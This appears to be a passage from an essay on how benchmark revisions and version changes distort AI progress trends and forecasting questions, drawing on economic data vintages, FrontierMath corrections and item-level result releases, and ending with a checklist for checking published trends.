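Economists have long worked with records that change after publication, since statistical agencies revise output and employment figures as more information arrives. Croushore and Stark (2003), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, describe a collection of vintages, which are snapshots of the major US economic series as they stood each quarter. They used it to test whether the findings of well-known economics papers held up with data from other vintages.

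Vintages also give a fairer test of forecasting methods. Croushore and Stark explain in an article for non-economists that a researcher usually develops a forecasting method by checking how well it explains past data. If those data include later revisions, the method has used information that no forecaster had at the time. Their working paper, *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2000), gives an example in which revisions change the forecasts themselves.

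In the invented series, a forecaster in year 1.5 would see only the four scores on the old version. Extending the trend in those scores by a year gives a forecast of 70%. The system tested in year 2.5 scores 82% on the corrected version, so the forecast looks 12 points too low. That system would have scored 65% on the old version, so the forecast was 5 points too high for the version it was based on. An analyst who has only the revised series cannot reconstruct this forecast or tell why it was wrong.

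Epoch AI's page for the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has much of what a benchmark archive would need. Epoch AI kept the page online after the correction, with a dated changelog that gives a new version number even to upgrades of the testing software. The changelog lists the models whose scores changed in January 2026 but not their earlier scores, and it doesn't list the models that Epoch AI re-ran after raising the text limit.

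A full archive would keep each score with its date, benchmark version, harness version, settings and number of failed runs. It would show a corrected score beside the old one and keep a withdrawn score visible with the reason for withdrawal. Without the old scores, nobody can check whether a published trend fairly represented the record at the time.

Zhu's paper shows the value of keeping a superseded result. In the first version, Zhu estimated that prices at constant quality fell by about 52% a year up to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies, and the two sources covered different listings. The median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August. Zhu concluded that the change of source had caused August's fall in the index, ended the main analysis in July and lowered the estimate to 40% a year.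 Zhu reports both results and discloses that the new end date was chosen after seeing the August figures.

### Releasing results item by item

An archive is most useful if it records which items each system got right. Suppose the invented benchmark has 100 items. From those records, an analyst can drop the 20 faulty items and recalculate the first four scores from the other 80 without rerunning the old models. The recalculated scores are 26.9%, 37.8%, 50.0% and 62.2%.

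The correction to FrontierMath Tier 4 left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged. A trend based on those problems would have no version break, because old and new models would answer identical questions. It would be noisy, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model that solved half of them.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, proposes making such releases normal practice. It introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry must include the benchmark's version, and the format has fields for the exact input, the model's settings, its response and the score.

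The paper also shows how item-level results can reveal problems that a total score hides. One method compares success on an item with success on the rest of the test. Stronger models should do better on a good item, but on some MMLU items the relationship was close to zero or negative, which can indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. This method would not have found the faulty items in the invented series, because every model fails them and so strong and weak models get the same result.

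Another example comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. One type of question states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 questions by which models answered them correctly, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some of the difference between models' scores may therefore reflect which animals they tended to name rather than how well they reasoned.

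Evaluators have already covered the largest expense of producing these data, which is running the models. To publish the data, they would still have to convert, check and upload the results, and somebody would have to fund the storage and maintenance of a shared archive. For a well-known benchmark, this seems like little work and money compared with the benefit of being able to repair years of scores.

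The greater risk is leakage, because published items can more easily enter training data. The paper argues that developers could filter their data against the published items. That would catch exact copies, but existing filters missed nearly all the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found. The paper also suggests keeping some items private, limiting access to approved researchers, or delaying publication. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards would work over time. A delayed release would also create a new break in the record, because only models trained after the release could have learned from the published items.

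An evaluator could provide much of the benefit for trends without publishing the questions, by giving each question a permanent code and releasing only the code, the version and whether each model passed. Outsiders could then recalculate old scores after a correction, although they could not judge which questions were faulty. Releasing full responses is riskier because models often restate the question in their answers. For private tests such as FrontierMath, a table of passes and fails is the best compromise.

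### Forecasts on benchmarks that change

A change of version can also decide who wins a forecasting contest. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is about the highest score achieved by 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of "comparable difficulty", the question resolves on that version. The organisers can adjust or disqualify scores inflated by contamination, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision.

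Some time after GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, traders gave a 30% chance to a score from 60% to just under 70%, the most popular range, and a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the benchmark. If faulty problems never earned credit, the same performance would have scored about 61% on the old version. The choice of version could therefore determine whether the result fell in the range traders thought most likely or in one they thought very unlikely.

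Other questions have different rules, and each can fail in its own way.

- A Manifold question about reaching 80% on FrontierMath counts only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds problems. The rule does not mention repairs to existing problems. If it means the uncorrected version, 80% may be impossible, and evaluators may stop running new models on it.
- Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026* uses the latest official version and resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result that year. Forecasters then have to predict changes to the test as well as progress in AI.
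- Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the figure for Humanity's Last Exam that the Center for AI Safety's website shows at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. This leaves little to argue about, but a mistake on the website at that hour would count.

Organisers can also cancel a question. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked for the highest scores on four benchmarks before September 2026. The site annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4 and resolved the other three. Annulment avoids rewarding people for an ambiguous result, but it wastes their forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy.

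Correcting a benchmark can change how a resolved forecast should be interpreted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from an AI Digest survey with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. About 43% of the original problems later needed correction or removal, so the same system might have scored as much as 71% on a corrected test. The forecasters came close to the published score but may have underestimated the system's ability.

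People draw wider conclusions from such results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. If the FrontierMath score was wrong by up to 30 points, that result gives little support to the inference.

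A forecasting question that resolves "no" can mislead in the same way. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved "no". Forecasters had presumed that 10% of the problems contained errors, and had treated this as a reason the threshold was less likely to be reached. Over 40% of the problems contained errors, so even a system that could solve every sound problem might have scored below 85%.

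A good forecasting question would specify the benchmark version, the harness, the source and the date, and what happens if any of these changes. Where possible, organisers could also publish one result on the version that forecasters knew, to test their predictions of the score, and another on the corrected version, which would show more about progress in AI.

### Checking a published trend

A reader can check most claims about benchmark trends with the following steps.

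1. Find the version, harness and date for each score, and mark every change on the chart.
2. Look for systems with scores on both sides of a change. If their scores moved, rescale the older results or leave out the systems that nobody has re-run.
3. Fit the trend within one version and compare the slope with the published one.
4. Treat scores near the ceiling, and runs with many technical failures, as bounds.
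5. Recalculate the slope with no leaked items, with a constant share and with a growing share.
6. Remove the first and last points in turn, since they usually have the most influence on the slope.
7. Compare the claim with the full range of results. If progress speeds up under only some of these treatments, the record does not establish an acceleration.
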